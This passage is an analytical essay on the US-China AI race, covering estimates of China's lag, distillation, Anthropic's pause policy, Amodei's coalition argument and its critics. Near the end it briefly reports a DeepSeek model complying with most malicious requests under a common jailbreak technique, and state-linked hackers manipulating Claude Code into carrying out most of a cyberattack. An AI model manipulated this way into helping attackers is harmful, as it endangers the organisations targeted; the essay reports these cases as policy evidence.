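These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI decides the outcome, so whatever the losers build afterwards makes no difference. They fix each team's capability at the start, so nobody can copy the leader or work harder to catch up. They also assume that the leader knows exactly how dangerous its system is and always uses any spare lead to make it safer. A real company might prefer to use that lead to earn more revenue or get further ahead.

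Anthropic made the same case in its May 2026 paper on competition with China. It argued that if Chinese companies are level with American ones or close behind, firms in both countries will feel more pressure to release products without "prudent pre-deployment safety measures", and governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It wanted the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months but, unlike Amodei in the interview, didn't suggest how much of that lead should go to safety. In its favourable scenario for 2028, the lead is 12 to 24 months and still growing, which is hard to reconcile with American companies using part of it to slow down.

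For the argument to work, the United States must have a lead, and people must be able to measure it well enough to know how much of it they can give up. The leading company must use that time for safety work, and its American rivals must not overtake it. China must also not respond by speeding up.

### How far behind China is

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, whose index combines results from many benchmarks. Chinese models have reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

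Most estimates made in 2026 put Chinese models four to ten months behind, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with published questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. He suspects that Chinese companies are training their models to do well on the published tests, perhaps without meaning to. An American government study in May found a gap close to the one he measured on private benchmarks.

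Other estimates cover only open-weight models. The UK's AI Security Institute judged that the best Chinese ones matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, NDTV reported. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete and estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

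By late November 2026 the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch estimate that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and says the gap could reach nine months. One reason is an American rule, in effect since 19 November, on overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Zhipu's next model was due that month and may now slip into 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, said its major releases could be more than a year apart, instead of about six months, if it lost all its overseas computing power. Both predictions come from anonymous sources, and the rule lets existing suppliers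 apply for permission to continue.

All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that one can also ask how long China will take to match today's best American model. A buffer depends on that second figure, which has to be forecast. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The American think tank IAPS expects a Chinese equivalent by February 2027, about ten months later, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*. A co-founder of Zhipu has promised one by the end of 2026.

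The uncertainty about the lead is about as large as the buffer. Suppose American companies stopped work for six months while China continued at its usual pace. They would end up four months ahead if their true lead had been ten months, but two months behind if it had been four. On present evidence, nobody could be confident that American companies could take Amodei's six months without falling behind, unless Chinese progress also slowed.

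Better measurement might help less than it seems. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams are safest when none knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams and the same settings as before, the chance of disaster is 50% when nobody knows and 67% when everybody does. Teams that find they are close together cut corners on safety, which outweighs the extra care taken by leaders who find they are far ahead.

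### What China would do if America slowed down

In December 2026 ChinaTalk published an analysis of whether Chinese companies would keep progressing as fast if American ones slowed down. It concluded that Chinese companies depend on American work so heavily that a slowdown is "more compatible with sustaining the US lead than many people currently think". It estimated that China is six to seven months behind, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the Americans so closely.

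The estimate starts from work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP calculated that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimated that Chinese companies recover 6.5 months of that lead, or half, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It based this figure on the limited evidence available, such as DeepSeek's own distillation experiments with R1.

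Distillation can have a large effect. A small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's best model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The article puts the gap at three to six months and quotes an estimate by Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft that it could almost double without distillation.

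According to ChinaTalk, followers have other advantages. They can buy training data and practice environments for their models much more cheaply a few months after the leaders have used them. They can also read about promising techniques, hear gossip from researchers, or steal secrets. Sometimes just knowing that something can be done is enough. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

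Converting compute into months is the shakiest part of the estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, 16 times the compute would give a lead of 14 to 29 months. IFP's rate is less encouraging for Amodei, because if 16 times the compute gives a lead of 13 months, a two-year lead would take roughly 170 times the compute, even if Chinese companies copied nothing.

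ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, the government restricts what companies can use to build models, for example by limiting their compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to erase much of the American lead, but not all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. By IFP's figures, a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months. That advantage is four doublings, so American companies that gave up half their compute would eventually lose a little over three months.

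In the other scenario, companies keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. Capabilities keep growing as fast as before, so this isn't strictly pacing. Chinese companies would have only older models to learn from, so ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold steady or widen.

How much progress Chinese companies would make during an American pause depends on how heavily they rely on American models. Suppose the gap is 6.5 months, and American companies either stop development for six months or keep developing but release nothing new. If Chinese companies don't rely on American models, they make six months of progress in that time. If they rely on them as heavily as IFP estimates, their own work alone would leave them 13 months behind, and using American models lets them close half the distance to the best publicly available one.

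| Gap in months | China progresses independently | China makes up half the distance by following |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| After a six-month stop in development | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| After six months without releases, to the best released American model | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| After six months without releases, to the best unreleased American model | 6.5 | 9.5 |

If American companies stop completely while China is following them, China's own work reduces the 13 months to seven, and copying halves that to 3.5. The United States loses three months of its lead instead of six. On the same assumptions, American companies could stop for 13 months before China caught up, compared with six and a half if China were independent.

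The calculation is too favorable to the United States in one respect, because it assumes that the loss of new American models would slow Chinese companies immediately. They would keep learning for some time from outputs they had already collected, so the gap would close faster at first and China would slow down later, possibly after American companies had started again. For a stop as short as six months, the remaining lead would probably be between 0.5 and 3.5 months, which is very thin given how uncertain all the estimates are. Holding back releases looks much safer, although the companies would lose revenue. According to ChinaTalk, that revenue wouldn't necessarily go to their Chinese competitors.

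American companies are also trying to stop Chinese companies from following them at all. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to under 1%. But ChinaTalk points out that anyone who uses a model for programming can still see the code it writes and the actions it takes. Chinese companies can test that code and train on whatever works.

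If the defences hold, the American lead should grow towards 13 months, but China would no longer slow down when America did. Hindustan Times compares Chinese companies to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who can sometimes go faster than the boat but never overtakes it, and suggests that American companies may come to regret cutting the rope. In the simple calculation, cutting it still helps them, because a six-month stop would leave seven months of a 13-month lead, compared with 3.5 months if China kept following.

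The longer-term effects are less clear. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one reported reason is that he thinks copying Claude can close the gap but will rarely put a company ahead. If American companies force the rest of the Chinese industry to reach the same conclusion, they may end up with more original competitors.

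China might also speed up because America is trying to stay ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too. A country that is behind may also take bigger risks, even if it doesn't go faster overall. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simulated race chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and also responded to how their opponents had behaved.

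A game of this kind is only weak evidence about Chinese companies or the Chinese government. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed model releases for three to six months while regulators worked out the country's first rules on generative AI, as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalled in *China's Mythos Moment*. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Chinese don't really believe in superintelligence and are content to follow a year or two behind. So China does not seem to be racing as recklessly as the argument's critics fear.

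An unsafe Chinese system would still be dangerous if it arrived ten months after a safe American one. Armstrong and colleagues leave this risk out because their model assumes that the first AI determines the outcome, whatever the losing teams do. Anthropic notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. A lead gives American companies time to make their own systems safe, and perhaps to prepare defences, but it does little to make Chinese systems safer.

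### Whether anyone would spend the lead

Nobody seems to have said how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes a trip to Washington on which several people said the United States should tighten export controls and stop distillation so that it could feel more comfortable about slowing down. When Qian asked how far ahead it would have to be, none of them had a clear answer, though the policies suggested "the larger, the better".

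Qian doubts that better benchmark results would change this, because people who fear losing can always point to some other Chinese advantage. They often cite electricity, which China generates about twice as much of as the United States, but most of it goes to industry, and it is little use to AI companies that don't have enough chips. They also cite talent, but 87 of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-educated researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did in 2025.

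David Sacks's public statements support this diagnosis. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". In January 2025 he had put the lead at three to six months and drawn much the same lesson. ChinaTalk, however, concludes that a lead of about seven months leaves room to slow down. If people can draw opposite conclusions from nearly the same lead, a slightly longer one probably won't settle the matter.

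American companies have used some of their lead for safety, at least by delaying releases. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, it gave them time to repair their software before others had a similar tool. According to Anthropic, the model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The head start was valuable because no Chinese company had an equivalent model ready to release. But restricting access to a finished model is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work on the next one.

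Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, sets out safety and security measures that must be in place before the company's models reach certain levels of capability. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't meet those requirements. Version 3.0, adopted in February 2026, tied pausing to holding a significant lead.

There is a good argument for the change. As in the invented example about testing, Anthropic would gain nothing by stopping while a less careful company was level with it, and it would have less influence over what happened next. But the original promise was valuable because it would have applied in a close race, when a company is most tempted to carry on. Anthropic says that precautions are most at risk when competitors are level, yet its policy no longer requires it to pause in that situation. The policy now includes part of the danger that Armstrong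 and colleagues described in their model of a race, where the leader's safety falls to zero as its lead disappears.

The new condition will also be hard to meet, because Anthropic's closest competitors are American. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI scored Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154 on its index, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 150, with overlapping margins of error. The leading models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek were at about 145. A seven-month American lead over China is therefore no use to an American company that is level with two others. If it stops for six months, the other two will probably pass it, and the country's lead will go unused.

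Theoretical work suggests the same. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. It also cites a finding by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. American companies often keep their best models private for months, so none of them can be sure how far ahead the others are.

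Amodei's solution is legislation. He told ChinaTalk that American companies can "all be brought under the same law", whereas relations between the United States and China are something like international anarchy. He was sceptical about agreements with Beijing but thought they were worth trying, even if they made things only 10% safer. His point about law is strong because a legal requirement to test for six months would slow Anthropic, OpenAI and Google equally, so none of them would lose its place by obeying.

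But the buffer then depends on Congress passing exactly the kind of law that opponents resist by pointing to China, an argument he called absolutely correct. To answer them, he would have to say how large a lead makes that argument wrong. He came closer in September 2026, when he wrote, in a passage Qian quotes, that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead without China pulling ahead. That sets a maximum for the slowdown but leaves open how large the lead must be before the slowdown can begin.

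## The argument that democracies must build advanced AI first

Amodei would want democracies to build the most powerful AI systems first even if every system reliably did what its owner wanted. He thinks the leading countries will set the rules for everyone else, and that AI could make repression easy and very hard to end.

Amodei and Anthropic developed this political argument between October 2024 and June 2026. Their view of the Chinese government barely changed, but he came to ask much more of democratic governments.

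### The entente strategy

Amodei proposed the entente strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about what AI could do for health and prosperity. He was less hopeful about politics. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, since it can help both sides in a conflict, and better propaganda and surveillance would be especially useful to dictators. He therefore argued that democracies would have to gain the upper hand deliberately.

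Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies build AI quickly, secure its supply chain, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from the coalition's adversaries. The coalition would use its AI to achieve military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. As the coalition grew, its worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the same deal.

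He hoped for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. That year is an odd model for a permanent outcome, since he had pointed out a few paragraphs earlier that Francis Fukuyama's prediction of a final triumph for liberal democracy had not come true, and that American policymakers had wrongly expected China to become more liberal as it grew richer. He still expected the health, education and prosperity that AI brings to favour democracy. His one new reason for hope was that democracies with superior AI might be able to supply information that autocracies couldn't block, including expert advice for dissidents on how to bring down a dictator.

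Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, welcomed the strategy as a peaceful way to change China's political system. In Corr's version, Beijing would get the benefits only if it stopped its aggression towards Taiwan and other neighbours, and AI would then defeat its censorship. Amodei didn't set those conditions, but Corr understood the general idea, and officials in Beijing could read it the same way. Amodei hoped the bargain would eventually weaken their hold on power, so it is hard to see why they would agree to it unless they had no choice. Tegmark, who considers the strategy fundamentally flawed, reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that some people privately call it "crush China".

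### Repression without human help

Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that dictators need people to carry out their orders, and that most people are only willing to be so cruel. He feared that AI could remove this limit. Armed drones could follow every citizen. A surveillance system could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. AI companions that had known someone for years could gradually persuade them to believe whatever the regime wanted.

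He also considered some reasons to worry less. Nuclear weapons might deter an AI-powered conquest, but he feared that powerful AI could find the submarines that carry them or disable the satellites that detect launches. Countries could develop defences, but he thought these would work only if the defender had comparable AI. Even if several powers balanced one another, each could repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI of their own.

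A government doesn't need the best model in the world to watch its own citizens. If Chinese models were 18 months behind American ones, the police in Xinjiang would get each new surveillance tool 18 months late. A lead could protect other countries from Chinese domination, but to protect people in China, the coalition would have to deny Beijing powerful AI altogether or force it to stop using AI to surveil them. Amodei wrote that a dominant coalition could "limit their AI totalitarian abuses", but he didn't say how.

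Amodei ranked the groups he feared, with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies, including his own. He wrote that democracies should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He ruled out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda completely, and wanted great caution over fully autonomous weapons. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before. That is true of its position on China, but not of its view of democratic governments, which Amodei had written about in 2024 mainly as something AI could improve.

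### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper of 14 May 2026 presents the argument as a choice between two futures. In the good one, Washington has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. The United States is 12 to 24 months ahead, so when an American company makes a breakthrough in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set the rules for advanced AI. Their lead also attracts more allies and customers, which strengthens the lead further.

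In the bad future, Washington hasn't closed the loopholes, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China's government and industry adopt AI faster than America's. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI from their data centres to poorer countries, and Chinese military hackers have broken into more of the world's infrastructure. Authoritarian governments therefore have much more influence over how people use AI.

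Anthropic sees the competition as having four fronts:

- **Intelligence:** which countries build the most capable models.
- **Domestic adoption:** which countries make the best use of AI in business and government.
- **Global distribution:** whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on.
- **Resilience:** which countries remain politically stable as AI disrupts their economies.

The paper considers intelligence the most important factor, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply abroad. It says little about resilience beyond calling it important. It recommends closing the chip loopholes, restricting Chinese access to American models, and promoting exports of American AI.

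Anthropic also has doubts about the word "race", which can suggest a finish line where one side wins for good. It describes "an ongoing contest for advantage" instead. This is a sensible correction and a clear change from the eternal 1991, but Anthropic doesn't keep to it. The same paper calls the competition for AI leadership "in large part a race for compute" and says it may be possible to "lock in" the American lead. Dropping the finish line also creates a problem for anyone who wants to use the lead for safety, because without a point at which the race is won, the leader always has a reason to put off slowing down.

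The paper does claim that a lead would have one safety benefit that doesn't require America to slow down. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and says they are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. It seems to think the lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing. This may be right, since a country that is far behind has more to gain from a deal. But Anthropic gives no example of a lead having this effect, and doesn't suggest anything Washington might offer in exchange for cooperation, such as access to some chips. A country that is behind may also suspect that a safety agreement is meant to keep it behind.

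### The coalition and its terms

In June 2026, Amodei returned to the idea of a coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and work together to keep both from adversaries. They would coordinate their safety rules and their approval of new medicines, defend each other against AI-powered attacks, and help each other if AI caused mass unemployment. In return, they would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. Democracies would join first, and other countries could follow if they met the coalition's standards. Amodei hoped the whole world would eventually join, and he wanted staying outside to become less and less attractive.

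He proposed four safeguards, mainly with the United States in mind. Courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, should have authority over autonomous weapons, perhaps through an off switch that judges control. Governments should not use fully autonomous weapons at home. Congress should stop agencies from getting around privacy protections by buying people's data from private companies. When a government takes action against someone, that person should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

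| | October 2024 essay | May 2026 paper | June 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Military superiority for a coalition of democracies | A lead of 12 to 24 months for America and its allies | A coalition that the whole world might eventually join |
| Offer to other countries | The benefits of AI, in return for support in promoting democracy | American AI exports, and safety talks with China | Membership, in return for meeting the coalition's standards |
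| Specific limits on how democracies use AI | None | None | Four safeguards, required of every member |

Making the safeguards a condition of membership is the biggest change. Read strictly, that condition would exclude the United States, because Amodei says American agencies can still buy data in this way. He also says each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so it is unclear who would enforce the rules. The other members would find it hard to expel the United States because it designs most of their chips.

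The timing is also a problem. Amodei thought powerful AI was probably a year or two away, and complained in the same essay that Congress can take several years to act. If he was right about both, the American government would have powerful AI before safeguards were in place.

His target for the lead also looks small next to his claims about what a lead would do. He wrote that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. Anthropic's target is a lead of one to two years, and he didn't say whether that would be enough for such a one-sided victory.

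### Whether a better model becomes lasting power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, wrote the most detailed critique of the 2028 paper, ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He lists seven assumptions that he thinks Anthropic hasn't justified, and compares its confidence to religious dogma. He had made some of the same points about Amodei's January 2025 essay, which presented a choice between a unipolar and a bipolar world.

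Ding begins with the predicted arrival date of transformative AI. In January 2025 Amodei predicted 2026 or 2027, and sixteen months later Anthropic was writing about 2028. Ding says he has heard since 2017 that AGI is two years away, and he expects next year's paper to be about 2030.

This is a little unfair, because Anthropic says only that it expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028. But Amodei's forecast did slip. The middle of his original range was about two years away when he gave it. In June 2026 he said one or two more years of progress would probably be enough, which puts the middle of his new range about 18 months away. Over those 17 months, the expected date moved back by about 11 months, so it came only six months closer. Two forecasts are too few to establish a trend, but if the date kept slipping at that rate, the AI he predicted would arrive in late 2030.

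The date matters because chip controls have drawbacks that grow over time. They may encourage China to develop its own advanced chips and build supply chains that later American controls can't affect. If AI will decide the balance of power by 2028, those drawbacks will mostly come too late to matter. If it takes ten years or more, as Ding thinks more likely, they could outweigh the benefits.

Ding has more evidence for his claim that countries are slow to make use of new technology. Anthropic says a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding found that the more than ten technologies he studied, all with uses across the economy, spread slowly. Armies took decades to benefit fully from electricity, and the main gains were in communication, transport and logistics, not in new weapons. He sees signs that AI will be similar. When three engineers at OpenAI built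 a product entirely from AI-written code, the team spent its Fridays for a time cleaning up bad output and had to reorganise its work around supervising AI agents, which would be much harder for a whole army.

The same lead in AI could be a modest advantage or an overwhelming one, depending on how quickly people can put AI to work. If America were 18 months ahead and an army needed six years to make full use of a new generation of AI, American forces would be only a quarter of the way through adopting it when China got equivalent models. If China adopted them at the same speed, it would never be more than a quarter of the full benefit behind. But if an army needed only three months, America would have 15 months of full use before China could begin.

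One reader objected that Ding hadn't taken seriously the possibility of AI improving itself very quickly. That is the best reply to the historical argument, because AI, unlike electricity, could redesign itself and advise generals on how to use it. Amodei gives the same reason for thinking that a lead might keep growing until nobody can catch up. Ding mentions rapid self-improvement but relies on a single experiment to answer the objection.

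Cyberattacks are another difficulty for Ding, since a government can use a model that finds software flaws without retraining an army or building factories. Firefox's developers got a great deal of use from Mythos Preview within weeks. Ding accepts that the model was a wake-up call. But he points out that Mozilla's work with it also showed that many of the company's systems were fairly well protected, and he doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders. His history is therefore less useful for predicting how AI will affect hacking than for predicting how it will change armies and economies, where it is a good guide at least if AI doesn't start improving itself rapidly.

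He also disputes Anthropic's claim that China would adopt AI faster. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, despite having large domestic suppliers such as Alibaba. His research suggests that the Chinese military is worse than the American one at sharing technology and staff with civilian industry. If so, China would probably still lag in using AI even if its models were equally good, which makes Anthropic's second scenario look less frightening.

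Ding thinks the choice between two scenarios is misleading. He quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who argue that the internet didn't make China, Russia or Iran democratic, and that Chinese versions of it are unlikely to make other countries authoritarian. He adds that people already mix American and Chinese AI. For example, the American company Perplexity lets its subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

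This is a good argument against the idea that Chinese technology spreads Chinese politics. Because the internet never replaced the secret police, the argument is weaker against Amodei's main fear, which is that existing dictatorships will become permanent because they no longer need people to obey them.

Ding welcomes Anthropic's interest in safety talks but says that tighter chip controls will make cooperation harder. One idea for enforcing an AI agreement is to build features into chips that let each side verify how the other is using them. China would have little reason to accept such features in American chips that it isn't allowed to buy. Ding accepts that the controls might be worth this drawback, but he complains that Anthropic never mentions it.

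### Whether American control would be safe

Anthropic's paper has no scenario in which the United States gains a commanding lead and its government abuses it. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, raised this objection to Amodei. It accused him of explaining how terrible the power of AI could be while helping to give it to the American military, under a president who, it said, had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another into submission. It called his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic.

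The charge is too strong, because Amodei put democracies second on his list of dangers. He compares them to an immune system, which people need to fight disease but which can also turn on the body. He supports arming them anyway because he sees no other way to defeat autocracies. That is reasonable if democracies are less dangerous than autocracies and the limits he wants are in force. Neither is guaranteed, and Anthropic addressed its May 2026 paper to people who could impose those limits but did not ask for any of them.

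In an April 2025 debate on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called sanyer raised a deeper objection, that AI far more capable than people can't coexist with democracy. Whoever controlled it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, and courts, elections and a free press would no longer restrain them. If this is right, a democracy that builds such AI first may not remain a democracy.

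Another commenter answered that an AI system might find better ways to combine people's preferences, and so give them more influence over society than they have now. Sanyer thought this unlikely, because those who build the system would probably align it with themselves rather than with the whole country. Amodei's proposals are a more practical answer. Giving judges an off switch and citizens AI as good as the government's would make it harder for a few people to monopolise the technology.

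### How much worse a Chinese lead would be

That debate began when Tomás B. (2025), in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, asked whether anyone had written a justification for preferring that the US government (USG) get AGI first. He is a citizen of neither country and wanted to know what his life would be like as a foreigner under each.

The most popular reply, from Erich Grunewald, focused on institutions more than values. He argued that the Chinese state controls the media, so the world would be less likely to hear about accidents and reckless decisions there. He said the United States has voters, judges, journalists and non-profits who can push for regulation or resist an attempt to seize power. Jackson Wagner added that China had far fewer people working on the risks of superintelligent AI, and asked which Chinese companies had published safety plans as detailed as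 those of leading American companies. Mitchell Porter answered with a report from Concordia AI, which had counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in the six months to May 2024.

Research papers don't necessarily lead to safer products. Anthropic cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence that American companies take more care to prevent misuse, at least with the models tested, but it doesn't show which country would be better at keeping control of a much more powerful system.

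Other commenters were less sure that America was the better choice. One expected the CCP to share the wealth from AI more fairly than American billionaires would. Wagner agreed that Xi Jinping seemed sincere about reducing inequality, but thought the repression in Xinjiang was a bad sign in someone who might control humanity's future. Another commenter, Afterimage, said foreigners should care about who was in charge when powerful AI arrived, and saw little difference between Trump and Xi. Afterimage thought the best argument for America was that someone more ethical would probably replace Trump within four years. Elections do have that advantage, but it would matter little if Amodei's dates were right and powerful AI arrived before the next presidential election.

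*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a non-American author, argues for an American lead. The author concedes that a CCP that could no longer lose power might relax some of its controls on speech, and that most people might live fairly well. But entrenched dictatorships have rarely relaxed their control. The author worries most that power would stay with a few leaders, and that a society unable to question them would be less likely to notice its moral mistakes, for example in how it treats animals or digital minds. Taiwan shares much of China's culture but is more pluralistic, which suggests that the problem is the system of government and not Chinese values.

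One commenter slightly preferred a future dominated by the CCP, despite their family's history with the party, and considered both futures extremely risky if powerful AI came soon.

The author also expects a Chinese lead to be worse for safety. Since America is ahead now, China could probably gain only a small lead, which would leave it no spare time to work on safety. America might have that time, though the author isn't sure it would use it. China might have one safety advantage, since the state could bring all its developers under central control and stop them from racing each other.

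This part of the case for an American lead depends on the size of the lead as well as who holds it. The argument about institutions doesn't depend on the size of the lead, but it holds only if courts, voters and journalists can still restrain a government that has powerful AI. Amodei's safeguards are meant to preserve that ability, so anyone persuaded by his political argument has a strong reason to want them in place before America wins.

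## The argument that safety and security help America compete

Several safety advocates argued that safety and security work would help America compete. They disputed David Sacks's view that safety rules handicapped American companies but not Chinese ones.

Safety advocates were making at least three different claims. One is that guarding AI companies against spies and copycats protects the American lead. Another is that safety rules are too small a burden to lose that lead. A third is that the rivalry is dangerous enough to give both countries a selfish reason for restraint. People often conflate these claims, but good evidence for one may not support the others. For instance, making a model impossible to steal doesn't make it controllable.

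### Stolen weights and copied answers

A Chinese company that is short of chips can still get American capabilities by stealing a model's weights, through hacking or with an insider's help, or by distilling the model. Distillation doesn't require a break-in, but it usually produces a weaker imitation. Defences against theft do little to stop it, because distillers use the model's answers, which its developer has to sell to make money.

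On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan. It warned that the theft of "even a single frontier model" could significantly harm the whole export control system, since the thief would get a model trained on chips it wasn't allowed to buy. Amodei's January essay on the controls had not mentioned this danger.

Anthropic wanted intelligence agencies to exchange information about threats with AI companies and to speed up security clearances for the companies' staff. It wanted NIST, the government's standards agency, to write security standards for AI data centres and for encryption that protects weights even while a model is running. The only pressure these proposals put on companies to improve their security was commercial, through the terms of government contracts.

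In its submission, Anthropic also asked the government to keep its AI Safety Institute and to build up its own ability to test models, American or foreign, for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet was getting better at helping with parts of biological weapons development. It had also found that DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about making such weapons, even when the questioner was obviously malicious, though it didn't consider R1 capable enough to be a direct threat. The American government's later tests, described above, also found DeepSeek's safeguards weak. Anthropic thought the law should require developers to test for these dangers if there was evidence of critical risks, but that the government first had to be able to judge the evidence.

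Much of the rest of Anthropic's submission was about growth. It asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 and for AI tools wherever federal employees handle text, images, audio or video. The security request that came closest to addressing loss of control was a proposed study of how to keep control of "highly agentic models", which can carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic later said in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission.

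In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to any company more than 50% owned by firms based in China or another restricted region, wherever the company operates. It already refused to sell in China, but Chinese companies were using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic explained the new rule in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), saying that Chinese law could force such customers to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they might distil Claude or use it to compete with American technology companies.

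Tarun Chhabra, one of the people linked to the October 2022 chip controls, was by then Anthropic's head of national security. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December that controls on physical chips were necessary but not enough, because Chinese companies could rent chips and use American models remotely. He asked Congress and the administration to consider industry-wide restrictions on Chinese companies' access to the best models. Anthropic had already restricted their access on its own.

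Chhabra also proposed that America and its allies agree on voluntary standards for "trusted AI". Developers would test models before release and publish system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. He expected customers in allied countries to prefer American models because leading Chinese companies rarely publish such details. This is the most direct version of the idea that safety helps America compete. It may work, but he offered no evidence that customers choose models this way. He also listed "misaligned behavior" among the risks of Chinese models, but American models can have the same fault, and publishing a system card doesn't fix it.

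In one of his examples, hackers misused an American model without stealing or distilling it. In September 2025 Anthropic caught them using its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored them. The AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The hackers had manipulated the model into helping them, so better protection for its weights would have made no difference. But because the model was running under Anthropic's supervision, the company could detect and disrupt the attack, which it couldn't have done if the hackers had been running a stolen copy.

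### The distillation campaigns

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was trying to copy, according to Anthropic |
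|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and ways to handle politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Programming, data analysis, use of software tools, and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and use of software tools |

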